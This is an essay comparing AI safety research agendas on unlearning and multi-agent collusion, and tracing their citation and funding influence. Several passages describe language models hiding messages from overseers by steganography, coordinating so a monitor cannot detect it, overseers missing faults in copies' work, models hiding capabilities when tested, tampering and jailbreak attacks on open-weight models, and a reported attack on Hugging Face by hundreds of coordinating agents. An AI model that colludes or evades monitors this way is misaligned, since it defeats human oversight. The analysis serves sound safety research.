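*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a general survey published two years before the attack on Hugging Face, warns that it isn't enough to test agents one at a time, because systems that are safe individually can be unsafe together. It covers the problem in about four pages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' later paper has the same central claim, so a specialist paper has to offer more than the warning.

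One way to judge an open-problem paper is by how much each entry helps a researcher who wants to work on the problem. A good entry defines the problem clearly enough for two researchers to agree on whether a case counts. It explains the mechanism behind the problem and gives numerical evidence of the effect's size. It also names an experiment to run next and a test that would show whether the problem has been solved. Even a long entry can lack all five of these, though a single sentence can be enough to supply one.

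### How much space each document gives

Hendrycks et al. and Anwar et al. surveyed the whole field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, also covers the whole field. The table compares these three surveys with the specialist papers by Barez et al. and Hammond et al.

| Document | Main text | On unlearning | On multi-agent safety |
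|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 13 pages | 4 sentences | 1 clause about cooperation |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | About 100 pages | Parts of several subsections; 6 questions | About 4 pages; 9 questions |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | About 40 pages, plus a companion report on agents | 1 of 4 priorities for biology and chemistry; 1 of 5 for open-weight models | 1 of 6 priorities for agents in the economy; about 3 pages in the companion report |
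| Barez and colleagues, 2025 | Roughly 1,900 words on open problems | 7 problems | Not a subject |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | 48 pages | Not a subject | 40 research directions |

The counts follow each document's layout. Anwar and colleagues number their questions, and the six on unlearning are those about removing, withholding or blocking a capability (65, 76, 78, 82, 83 and 84). Hammond and colleagues list their research directions in an overview table. Barez and colleagues don't number their questions, so their count is the number of headed problems, although the one about neurons and representations alone contains nine separate tasks. The count for the Singapore Consensus is the number of items in its lists of priorities for each policy area.

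The specialist report on multi-agent risks is much longer than the survey's section on the subject, but it also covers more. Its discussion of failure modes and risk factors takes up 33 pages and contains 40 research directions, or about 0.8 pages for each. That is roughly twice the space the survey gives each of its nine questions (about 0.4 pages), and some of the report's space goes to case studies.

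Barez and colleagues are brief even for a survey. Their central argument is that a model can rebuild dangerous capabilities from harmless knowledge, but their section on that problem is one paragraph of four sentences. Other sections return to the idea without adding an experiment.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) helps explain why a survey can be broad without being deep. Its planning committee combined earlier lists of priorities, including those of Hendrycks and Anwar, with the first International AI Safety Report. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed the draft, and the final text was meant to reflect broad agreement. This process is good for finding widely accepted priorities, but it produces no new experiments. The table uses the 2026 edition because it updates the earlier one.

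The ratings exclude the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because it summarises evidence and doesn't set a research agenda. The Singapore contributors say their own document complements the report by focusing on the agenda.

Some of the people who wrote the 2024 survey also worked on subfield papers, so readers are to some extent comparing a short and a long treatment by the same people. Six of them, including Hammond, Chan and Schroeder de Witt, later co-wrote the multi-agent report, and four others, including Casper and Krueger, co-wrote the unlearning paper. The survey also cites a section of a 2024 text by Hammond and colleagues, apparently a draft of the multi-agent report that came out in 2025.

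### The two problems side by side

The next table uses the five criteria to rate coverage of two problems, relearning after unlearning and collusion between agents. "Partly" means the passage gives something useful but leaves out a step a researcher would need. The ratings for the Singapore Consensus cover its lists of priorities for cyber misuse, biology and chemistry, agents, and open-weight models. These lists are brief because they are written for policymakers and refer to the main report for technical detail.

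| Problem and document | Definition | Mechanism | Numbers | Next experiment | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning: Hendrycks and colleagues | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Relearning: Anwar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Relearning: Singapore Consensus 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Relearning: Barez and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
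| Collusion: Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Collusion: Anwar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Collusion: Singapore Consensus 2026 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Collusion: Hammond and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

The 2024 survey covers relearning better than the specialist paper that followed it. The specialist report by Hammond and colleagues has a clear advantage on collusion because it gives numbers. Specialising doesn't seem to produce depth by itself, and that report's depth came from collecting cases and running experiments.

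### Relearning after unlearning

In an 83-word passage from 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested teaching models to forget hazardous capabilities and warned that it may be hard to tell whether a capability is truly absent, partly removed or "merely obfuscated". That difficulty later dominated research on the unlearning method RMU.

They also suggested a good way to check tools that look for hidden abilities, which is to implant one deliberately and see whether the tool finds it. Researchers could check unlearning tests in the same way, by teaching a model an invented fact, suppressing it by a known method and then attacking the model without mentioning the fact. If the fact comes back, it must have been in the weights. This would answer Feng and colleagues' objection that some tests supply the information they are meant to recover.

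Anwar and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why knowledge returns. Large pretrained language models resist catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones, so fine-tuning doesn't easily erase unwanted knowledge. Earlier studies suggest that the models' size and the transformer architecture, the design behind nearly all current language models, are partly responsible.

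Another explanation treats the error that training reduces as the height of a landscape, where each location is a possible setting of the weights. Pretraining leaves the model in a valley, and fine-tuning may move it only a short way within that valley. The settings that held the old skill are then still close by, and a little more training can bring the model back to them.

Anwar and colleagues note that this research on resistance to forgetting used image models or fairly small language models trained for specific tasks, so they ask how that resistance depends on a language model's size, architecture and training method. A researcher could start measuring this right away. Barez and colleagues say only that many unlearning methods mask a capability and leave the neural patterns behind it largely untouched.

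The survey also lists criteria for good unlearning. It should work when circumstances change, do better than instructing the model not to use the knowledge, and leave unrelated abilities intact. It should also withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning or by putting examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' tests with supplied passages later showed that resistance to restoring knowledge through the prompt matters.

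Two of the survey's questions have proved especially relevant to later work. One is whether developers could pretrain models to resist learning harmful tasks, which is close to what Glarou and Jaggi tried in 2026. The other is whether distillation removes unwanted capabilities. Anwar and colleagues got the idea from a report that GPT-4 Turbo, which they describe as a compressed and distilled version of GPT-4, was much worse at responding to text written in ciphers. Their question was about capabilities that developers don't know a model has, whereas Lee and colleagues distilled models after suppressing a known one. Lee and colleagues' success therefore supports the general idea but doesn't settle whether distillation removes unknown capabilities.

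Barez and colleagues' entry on relearning has about 107 words, while the survey's two main paragraphs on forgetting have about 310. The entry does add that fine-tuning on even harmless, unrelated data can restore the removed knowledge, so a customer could undo the unlearning by accident. Barez and colleagues also warn that methods designed to resist tampering are less efficient, less stable and harm performance on ordinary tasks. But they end by calling for benchmarks and better techniques without describing either.

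They come closer to a test earlier in the paper, where they list resistance to relearning among five ways to evaluate a method and mention that work on image models had measured how long relearning took. They don't say how long would be enough, so one could call a model resistant whether it relearned after 10 steps of fine-tuning or after 10,000.

A usable test would specify the attacker's resources and a model for comparison. For example, developers might agree that an attacker may fine-tune on 10 million tokens and that the unlearned model must then score within 2 percentage points of a model trained without the hazardous material. These thresholds are arbitrary, and the comparison model may itself learn quickly, as Rosati and colleagues found. But an agreed test would at least let researchers tell whether a new method was an improvement.

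Some of the differences between the documents are due to their age. The WMDP benchmark didn't exist in 2021, so Hendrycks and colleagues could hardly have given figures for unlearning in language models. Barez and colleagues had much more research to draw on in January 2025. They cite several experiments on relearning but give no numerical results, so a reader can't tell whether the attacks recovered a tenth of the lost knowledge or nearly all of it.

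The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives developers the most useful guidance of the four. It calls on them to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes before releasing its weights, to see what others could make it do. It also describes careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. That comparison would help a company choosing between filtering and unlearning more than another warning about unlearning would.

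### Collusion between agents

Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss collusion. They come closest when they say that using machine learning to help people cooperate may become a research area, citing a 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues that had already warned that pricing algorithms might learn to collude. Their paper's short length (13 pages) and focus on individual systems explain the omission better than its date does.

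Anwar and colleagues mainly study collusion through steganography, which means hiding messages in something that looks innocent, such as an ordinary email. They cite an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which language models began to do this without being rewarded for it, even when their instructions forbade it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that collusion doesn't require an intention to deceive. Training agents to do a shared task well may be enough to produce secret communication if it makes the task easier.

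The conclusion fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well, but the emphasis on hidden messages would have misled investigators, because the agents in that attack wrote to one another openly.

One countermeasure in the survey is to paraphrase every message before passing it on. Suppose two agents use "begin" to stand for 0 and "start" to stand for 1. A paraphrasing program that chooses between the two words at random destroys the hidden signal. But if the agents signal 0 by recommending a train and 1 by recommending a plane, a faithful paraphrase has to preserve the signal, because the recommendation is part of the message's ordinary meaning.

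Anwar and colleagues make this point about meaning in a separate section on monitoring a single agent. They add that it may be impossible to limit steganography without making agents worse at communicating or more predictable. Anyone who reads only the pages on collusion will miss the argument, though the survey does contain both parts of it.

The survey also gives a reason why much of the earlier evidence may not apply to language models. Most research on groups of agents uses small programs that learn by reinforcement to pursue an explicit goal. Language models are much larger, learn mostly from human writing and have no explicit goal of that kind, so methods that work on the small programs may not transfer. Fish and colleagues partly addressed this concern for pricing when they found that language models, like the small programs, settled on prices above the competitive level.

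Hammond and colleagues spend about three pages on collusion and, unlike the surveys, give figures from a real market, German petrol stations. Anwar and colleagues, writing earlier, cite the same study without its results, so Hammond and colleagues could give more detail because they chose to examine the case, not because they wrote later. They overstate the study's findings, but readers can notice the mistake by checking the figures against the source, which they couldn't do with a general statement that collusion occurs.

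Hammond and colleagues also propose three research directions on collusion: detecting it, preventing it, and finding out how it would affect safety methods in which one AI system checks another. None of the documents specifies what result would show that a method had solved the problem.

For markets, such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Suppose sellers would charge 4 under full competition and 6 if they acted as a single company. Agents that settle on 5.5 have moved 75% of the way from the first price to the second. A regulator could require pricing agents to stay below 10% over a long simulation, even when they are instructed to increase profits.

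Overseers are harder to test. A company could plant 100 faults in work by copies of the overseer's own model and another 100 in work by unrelated models. If the overseer reports 60 of the faults in its copies' work and 90 of the others, it isn't a reliable check on its copies. But it may be missing those faults because the copies share its blind spots, not because it is protecting them. Anwar and colleagues discuss such shared weaknesses separately, as correlated failures, and ask whether making agents more diverse would help. Diversity might well help with blind spots, but agents that can communicate might still collude.

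The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers how collusion works in less detail, but in a wider context. Its priorities include adversarial tests of agents working together and monitoring deployed groups of agents for coordinated misuse. The companion report covers multi-agent stability and nine other principles, including traceable identity and the ability to interrupt agents, both of which mattered in the Hugging Face attack. The contributors acknowledge that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than some of the others.

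### Connections between problems

A field-wide survey can compare solutions that specialists usually study separately. Suppose a company wants to stop its laboratory agent from ever producing a toxin. It could remove the agent's knowledge of toxins, cut off its access to the web, or limit what the laboratory equipment will do. A paper on unlearning will mostly compare ways of removing knowledge. In their field-wide survey, Anwar and colleagues propose comparing limits on what an agent knows with limits on what it can observe and do. The company needs the results of that comparison before it decides whether to pay for unlearning.

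Anwar and colleagues also suggested in 2024 that changes to pretraining might be more promising than unlearning, and the experiments on filtering have since given this some support. Elsewhere in the survey they called existing filters insufficient and cited evidence that simple filters remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalised groups. The two judgements are compatible, because it is easier to recognise technical writing about pathogens than to decide whether a sentence is abusive. A specialist who had only filtered biology papers might not have noticed the effect on marginalised groups.

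Hendrycks and colleagues show how progress on one problem can help with others. Tools that detect unusual behaviour, for example, could reveal a cyberattack or an agent exploiting its reward, and trigger a safe shutdown. The survey also describes simple simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they were being monitored and behaved differently afterwards. The same worry applies to unlearning, though the survey doesn't make the connection. A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may have lost that knowledge or may be hiding it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus prioritises evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

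The shorter discussion loses nuance here too. Hendrycks and colleagues blame automated trading systems for the 2010 flash crash without qualification, whereas Hammond and colleagues mention evidence that complicates that explanation.

Specialist papers can also connect their subject to other areas. Hammond and colleagues spend about five pages on what multi-agent risks mean for the rest of AI safety, governance and ethics. They ask who is responsible when no single system caused a harm, and whether people with better agents will gain an unfair advantage. Barez and colleagues cover repeated unlearning and conflicts between unlearning and other safety measures, both of which get less attention in the 2024 survey's passages on unlearning. Their list gives someone who has already decided to work on unlearning more distinct problems to choose from than the survey does, even if many are only sketched.

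### A sense of proportion

The 2026 Singapore Consensus treats unlearning as one priority among several, whereas a specialist paper read alone may give the impression that its problems are the main obstacle to safety. For biological and chemical weapons, the Consensus lists unlearning alongside studies of how much a model really helps an attacker, filters for training data, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would still help if somebody restored the knowledge removed from a model, because the attacker would also need the materials.

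The Singapore contributors also say that more research isn't always what a problem needs most. They consider the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature, and they think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The Hugging Face attack somewhat supports this, since OpenAI could have acted on its early warnings.

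Anwar and colleagues keep a sense of proportion differently, by giving priority to challenges that are not speculative and that matter for current or forthcoming language models. By that standard, Hammond and colleagues would have had reason to give less space to emergent agency, since they had no case study of it in 2025. The 2026 incident then provided one, at least for a group's abilities, so a strict rule against speculation would have excluded a warning that proved useful.

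None of the surveys ranks its problems by how much harm a solution would prevent. The Singapore Consensus lists five priorities for open-weight models but doesn't say how a funder should divide money among them. Anwar and colleagues pose more than 200 questions, each meant to be about the size of a doctoral thesis, but give students little help in choosing one.

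## What the papers led to: citations, funding and later research

An open-problem paper is useful only if people work on its problems, and citations are the easiest sign of this to count. In spring 2026, the Longterm Wiki, a reference website, listed 111 citations for Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks, or about 8 a month since its release. The site marked only 7 as influential, which presumably means that those papers rely on the report rather than mention it in passing.

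A fair comparison with the field-wide surveys would need accurate citation counts from the same index on the same day. The same website's entry for Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 survey is unreliable. It lists 0 citations but 21 influential ones, which is impossible, and files the paper under "Unsolved Problems in Astrophysics". The index has probably confused two works with similar titles. The figure of 111 may contain errors too, and the papers can't be ranked by citations without reliable counts for the others.

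Even accurate citation counts are weak evidence that anyone took up a problem. Hammond and colleagues' report cites the 2016, 2021 and 2024 surveys together three times in its opening pages, each time to say that single systems are already unsafe or that most research is about them. An index would credit each survey with a citation, although these passages don't use any of the surveys' problems. Authors also cite themselves. If each of the report's 44 authors separately wrote one later paper that cited it, those papers would account for 44 of its 111 citations.

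Citations per month aren't comparable between old and new papers, because the size of the field changes. A paper cited by 1% of the field's new papers gets 20 citations a year if the field publishes 2,000 papers annually and 100 if it publishes 10,000. The starting date can also be unclear. Hammond and colleagues' report came out in February 2025, but Hammond had presented "a big list of risks" under the same title at a workshop in December 2023. Anwar and colleagues' survey appeared as both a preprint and a peer-reviewed journal article, so an index that treats the two as separate works will split its citations.

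### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Funding and new institutions are better evidence of influence, and the 2020 paper on cooperative AI has the most of it. The paper was presented around the time of the first Cooperative AI workshop, at NeurIPS that year. In May 2021, a comment in *Nature* by Dafoe and five others announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The center, a Swiss nonprofit, is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

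The Centre for the Governance of AI credits Dafoe and colleagues' paper with the foundation's creation. The timing is consistent with this, since the commitment became public about five months after the paper, but the Centre isn't impartial because Dafoe is its president. There might also have been other reasons to fund this work. Clifton had published his agenda on conflict between AI systems almost a year earlier, and he now works as a grantmaking officer for the same funder. The paper probably helped to secure the money, but outsiders can't tell whether the funder would have paid for similar research without it.

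According to its *Announcements*, the Cooperative AI Foundation made its first major grant, of $500,000, to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University led by Vincent Conitzer. The Center on Emerging Risk Research added $3 million. The laboratory's task was to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents, with a focus on cooperation, which is also the subject of Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 agenda. The foundation supported that work, so the agenda was partly a product of the funding that followed the first paper. The foundation also announced a $200,000 grant connected with Schroeder de Witt, who later led the paper on multi-agent security.

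The Cooperative AI Foundation has since offered research grants and doctoral fellowships and worked with two existing programmes for early-career researchers. It also sponsored the Concordia contest, one of the tests of cooperation that researchers built after the 2020 paper called for them.

The foundation has also based a principle for choosing projects on one of the paper's concerns. Dafoe and colleagues worried that the skills agents need for cooperation would also help them deceive and threaten. The foundation says it wants to advance abilities that increase social welfare in many settings faster than abilities that are equally useful for harm. This aim is sensible, but it doesn't give grantmakers a way to predict which kind of ability a project will improve.

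### Funding for research on groups of agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research grants closed on 18 January 2025, a month before it published the multi-agent report, so the published report can't have prompted those applications. A clearer case of funding that followed the report is the call announced in June 2026 in the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government funder, so the call combines public and private money. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports it.

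The full text of the call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists the multi-agent report as one of three papers that inspired it. The second, from Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of less capable, specialised systems. The third, from ARIA, argues for infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without intermediaries. Each paper came from one of the organisations behind the call, so a mention by a funder with no connection to the report would be stronger evidence of its influence. The other partners' agreement to fund this kind of work is still some evidence.

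The table matches the call's research areas with the closest directions in the 2025 report. The matches are approximate because the call doesn't list the source paper for each area.

| Area in the 2026 call | What applicants might study | Closest directions in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Virtual marketplaces and work that spans several organisations | Realistic simulations; tests against varied partners |
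| The science of agent networks | How group abilities emerge and how networks fail | Theories of emergent abilities; understanding unstable dynamics |
| Agent infrastructure | Whether systems for identity, reputation and commitment withstand stress | Secure protocols; institutions |
| Oversight and control | How to monitor groups of deployed agents and limit the harm they cause | Detecting threats; intervening in groups that act as one agent |

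The call improves on the report by treating testbeds as the first bottleneck, whereas Hammond and colleagues didn't rank their seven risk factors. According to *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from the Israeli university Technion, testbeds come first because progress in the other areas is hard to evaluate or compare without realistic, reproducible environments. The funders also prefer deep proposals to broad ones.

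The $10 million could fund 10 projects at the maximum grant of $1 million, or about 33 at the smaller tier's limit of $300,000. Applications closed in August, and the funders planned to notify applicants in autumn 2026. The call is evidence that the report's subject attracted money, but it will take at least a year or two to find out whether the funded research solves any of the problems.

The call may also miss some of them because it concentrates on agents that belong to different owners, on the grounds that market forces will take care of some other problems. A month after it opened, about 700 agents that all worked for OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had a commercial interest in preventing that and still failed, so philanthropists might reconsider how much they can leave to the market.

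### From one paper to the next

One argument can be traced through several of these documents by their citations. Dafoe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that aligning a machine with its user is a different problem from getting several users' machines to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues cite that paper, along with four other works, for the claim that agents aligned with different people may still conflict if those people's interests diverge. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call cites Hammond and colleagues for the claim that making individual models safe isn't enough. These citations are more informative than a citation count because in each case the earlier work is cited to show why the later work is needed.

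The call also mentions Clifton's agenda and Conitzer and Oesterheld's, but only in a list of thirteen earlier works, the oldest of which is Marvin Minsky's from 1986. The list doesn't include Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' paper, although the call's fourth area includes security. Their influence is more visible among practitioners, since the 2025 proposal to extend OWASP's threat-modelling guide draws on multi-agent security research.

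### The unlearning paper and its possible successor

There is much less evidence that Barez and colleagues' paper on unlearning was influential. The 2026 call is about groups of agents, and none of its four areas covers removing knowledge from a model. The paper's questions are easier to trace through the later work of its co-authors, especially Stephen Casper. He co-wrote the study that tampered with 65 models and the one that filtered biothreat material out of training data, both of which are directly relevant to relearning.

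FAR.AI, a research organisation, lists two further publications on its page *Stephen Casper*. One is TamperBench, from February 2026, which tests how well 21 open-weight models withstand nine types of attack, including fine-tuning. It measures how safe and how useful each model remains. Barez and colleagues had asked for better benchmarks of relearning without describing one, and TamperBench supplies part of what they wanted. Its developers say it addresses the lack of standard tests for open-weight models, which is a wider problem than relearning. It also covers attacks that make a model stop refusing requests, which can work on models that have not unlearned anything.

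The other is *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the list that proposed making models resistant to tampering during pretraining. It could reasonably be seen as a successor to the unlearning paper, because it starts from a developer's problem and can compare unlearning with filtering, tamper resistance and the other ways to control capabilities that Barez and colleagues wanted explored. But the shared author and overlapping subject don't show that the unlearning paper led to this one, since concern about models that people can download and modify would have been reason enough to write it.

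### Use in official documents

The field-wide surveys' role in official priorities is better documented. The first draft of the 2025 Singapore Consensus drew on the lists by Hendrycks and Anwar, so they helped shape what its participants discussed. This doesn't show that any government later changed its spending because of either survey.

The unlearning paper is connected to the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus through its co-author Stephen Casper. He is a writer for the first and a lead writer of the second, according to *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He also did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute. When the two documents discuss the limits of safeguards on open-weight models, they may reflect his experience and later experiments as much as the paper's 2025 list of open problems. A co-author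 who helps write a document can influence it more than a citation can, but Casper might have had that influence without the paper.

Government funding for AI safety isn't always tied to a particular list of open problems. In February 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had more than £27 million available, over three times the budget of the multi-agent call. The project had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects from 8 countries. The announcement describes its aim broadly, as developing methods that keep AI systems from behaving in unsafe or unintended ways. A grant from this fund for work on collusion, for example, would be consistent with the multi-agent report but wouldn't be evidence that the report led to it.

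### Would the research have happened anyway?

The people who wrote the papers on cooperation and multi-agent risk often decide, or advise on, what gets funded. Five of the 2020 paper's eight authors appear on the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of trustees and advisers. At least ten of the multi-agent report's 44 authors have worked for the foundation, served on its board or advised it. Hammond is its research director, and Clifton is a trustee. Seven of the 44 listed Google DeepMind, another partner in the 2026 call, as an affiliation.

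Usman Anwar, who led the 2024 field-wide survey, also works for the foundation as a research analyst. Dario Amodei, who led the 2016 survey, was on the foundation's first list of prospective trustees.

Because some of the same people fill several roles, a grant for a problem on the list may reflect what they already believed. This is not improper. Such overlap is inevitable in a small field, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *New Report*, openly describes the multi-agent report as the work of its staff and other researchers. Writing the list could still have helped them to persuade outsiders, such as Schmidt Sciences, which runs the 2026 call. Schmidt Sciences had its own interest in the subject by June 2025, when one of its staff co-wrote the proposals for securing an ecosystem of AI agents.

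The spread of AI agents gave researchers a reason to study them even without a list of open problems. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains the company's support for the call by saying that AI is entering a new era as it scales, after a decade in which the company focused on individual models. Researchers also reached similar conclusions about unlearning independently of Barez and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* found that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to limit what a generative model does. It came out in 2024, before the open-problem paper, and later appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings. Doubts about unlearning in later work could have come from either paper, or from experiments that repeatedly recovered the removed knowledge.

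The foundation asks whether the work under each possible grant is likely to be done anyway. Researchers could ask the same about the lists by comparing problems that a paper named with similar ones it left out. Suppose that each group of problems drew 50 studies a year before the paper, and that two years later the named problems drew 150 and the others 130. The named problems would have gained 100 studies a year, but 80 of those would match the growth of the field, so at most about 20 could be attributed to the paper. Even this would probably overstate the paper's effect, because authors tend to choose problems that they expect to become important, and such problems would attract more work even if nobody read the paper.

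## Do subfield lists fragment or sharpen research agendas?

A problem can attract more studies without getting closer to a solution, especially if researchers define it differently. A published list can lead them to adopt one definition, or it can add another to those already in use.

A list sharpens an agenda if it gives researchers a narrower statement of a problem, a way to measure it, or good evidence that a hoped-for solution won't work. For example, "agents may cooperate in harmful ways" is compatible with almost any result, but the narrower claim that two particular pricing agents will settle at least 10% above the competitive price can be tested. A list fragments an agenda if it gives an old problem a new name without mentioning the old one, or if researchers in two neighbouring subfields each leave a shared problem to the other. The same list can sharpen work on one problem and fragment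 work on another, so it makes sense to assess each problem separately.

### Collusion in 2020, 2025 and 2026

Dafoe and colleagues treated collusion as a possible downside of cooperative AI and gave it part of a short section. They compared it to students sharing answers in an exam and peer reviewers asking authors for money, since in both cases people cooperate where others rely on them not to. They asked when better cooperative skills do more harm than good, and how a social planner could encourage the right kinds of cooperation. Both questions are reasonable but too broad for an experiment to answer.

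In 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed collusion as one of the three main ways in which groups of agents fail. They wrote that, unlike earlier agendas on cooperative AI, theirs also discusses unwanted cooperation. But one of the agendas they name, Dafoe and colleagues' 2020 paper, has a section headed "Exclusion and Collusion", and three people worked on both papers. The 2025 discussion of collusion doesn't cite that section. Both draw on the same research into pricing algorithms, including work by Calvano and colleagues, so Hammond and colleagues seem to have come to the problem more through economics than through the 2020 list.

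The definition also became broader. Dafoe and colleagues mainly meant cooperation that undermines useful competition, whereas Hammond and colleagues include any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, even if the agents share a goal and nobody expected them to compete.

They added measurements. Besides the figures on petrol prices, they report an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), who asked one model to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that another model could read it without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%, while GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. These figures measure what the models could do when asked, not how likely they were to do it unasked. They are too old to be a guide to current models, but they gave later researchers a baseline.

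By April 2026, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues were making the narrower claim that agents can hide their coordination so well that a monitor can't tell it from harmless interaction, even if it sees every message. Someone could prove or disprove this for a particular monitor and channel. If it is true, a company can't protect itself just by reading more messages, and has to restrict what its agents can send or do. They describe the 2025 report as an early overview of their field and explain how their own paper differs, so readers of one can easily find the other. Their introduction supports the claim about hidden coordination with more specialised work, including that of Motwani, who co-wrote both papers.

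The narrower claim leaves out some kinds of collusion. An illustration in Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' paper shows two malicious agents exchanging hidden messages on a shared message board. Three months after that version appeared, OpenAI's agents used a message board to organise their attack on Hugging Face, but they wrote openly. Agents may not need messages at all. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents can also coordinate through a shared influence. For example, two shops' pricing agents that run on the same model might arrive at the same high price because they reason alike, and a monitor would find no message to decode. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discuss collusion in markets elsewhere, but a researcher who took hidden messages to be the whole problem would miss both cases.

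Collusion is therefore a much sharper problem than it was in 2020. The lists arguably did little to sharpen it, since economists measured the petrol margins and Motwani and colleagues ran the experiment on hidden messages. But they did put these results side by side, which was useful because a company that sets prices with AI agents may need to look for both kinds of collusion, and few people read both economics and cryptography.

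### Saying what a method cannot do

Barez and colleagues sharpened their subject in a different way, by separating uses of unlearning that sound alike. For example, unlearning can help against jailbreaks that use a weakness someone created by planting bad examples in the training data, because the developer can try to remove the effect of those examples. But other jailbreaks exploit abilities the model needs for ordinary work, such as following a user's instructions, and the developer can't remove those.

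By the test above, this is a narrower statement but not a refutation. Barez and colleagues call the rebuilding of dangerous capabilities from harmless knowledge an inherent limitation of unlearning, but they neither prove it nor say how much harmless knowledge a model would need. For relearning, they cite other researchers' experiments in which fine-tuning unlearned models quickly brought the knowledge back, but they cite no comparable experiment for rebuilding a dangerous capability.

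### New names for old problems

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make these papers' most direct complaint about fragmentation. They write that research on the security of interacting agents is scattered across seven fields, from cybersecurity and game theory to AI governance. They respond by introducing a new field, which will add to the fragmentation unless people in the other seven adopt its vocabulary.

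Schroeder de Witt and colleagues have a good reason for wanting a new field, because no existing one covers the whole problem. Cryptographers, for instance, have long studied Byzantine fault tolerance, which allows a group of computers to reach agreement even if some of them fail or send false information. But according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, cryptographers' threat models do not cover autonomous agents that talk to one another in ordinary language. A cryptographer could therefore do excellent work without ever studying how one agent persuades another to break a rule.

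The new field's boundaries are a bigger worry than its name. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include anything that a society of agents can affect or be affected by. They mention phishing attacks on developers and even political choices between social welfare and economic growth. It is hard to think of an AI security problem that falls outside a scope this wide. Dafoe and colleagues worried that "cooperative AI" could come to mean almost anything, and "multi-agent security" runs the same risk.

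A new name can still help. Dafoe and colleagues argue that "cooperative AI" conveys the research's purpose, whereas labels such as "game theory" and "strategic interaction" don't. A field's name also affects which problems look important. In a field devoted to cooperation, collusion is naturally a side effect to watch for. Researchers made it a main subject when they wrote a report on risks, and treated it as a threat to defend against when they wrote about security. If everyone had kept to the "cooperative AI" label, collusion might have stayed in a short section near the end.

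Fragmentation can also come from giving several problems the same name, as with the word "emergent". Hammond and colleagues use it for abilities that a group has but its members lack, and note that Wei and colleagues (2022) use it for abilities that appear in larger models but not smaller ones. Barez and colleagues write of capabilities that emerge when one model combines several pieces of knowledge. Someone who searches for "emergent capabilities" will find all three uses, and may mistake evidence about model size for evidence about groups of agents.

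### Dangerous abilities in harmless parts

The first and last of these meanings describe closely related problems. In both, harmless parts combine into something dangerous. Barez and colleagues consider parts inside one model, while Hammond and colleagues consider parts spread across several models that each seem safe alone. A company that removes dangerous knowledge from a model has to worry about both, because its customers may connect that model to others.

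*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* counts a fact as deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from the facts left in the model. Suppose that deducing a dangerous fact takes two harmless ones, a and b. One developer removes a from its model, and another removes b from a different model. Both models would pass a perfect test of deep unlearning, but the first still contains b and the second still contains a, so a single message between them is enough for either to deduce the dangerous fact.

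The danger depends on whether developers remove the same knowledge from their models. Suppose a task requires five pieces of knowledge, and each developer removes some of them at random. The table shows how often the models together still have all five.

| Pieces each developer removes | Two models (%) | Three models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One, at random | 80 | 96 |
| Two, at random | 30 | 69 |
| Three, at random | 0 | 18 |
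| The same one, by agreement | 0 | 0 |

Removing more pieces of knowledge helps, but each model also loses more useful knowledge. It works better if developers agree to remove the same single piece, and each model then loses less. Even without an agreement, real developers would do better than if they chose pieces at random, because they would probably all start with the most obviously dangerous one. But an agreement fails as soon as everyone has access to one capable model that still has the piece, or if an agent can find the piece online.

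Before removing a piece of knowledge from its model, a developer should ask how many other models will supply it. Removal does little good, however thorough, if every other model will, but it may do a lot if few others have that knowledge. The developer can't find this out by testing its own model.

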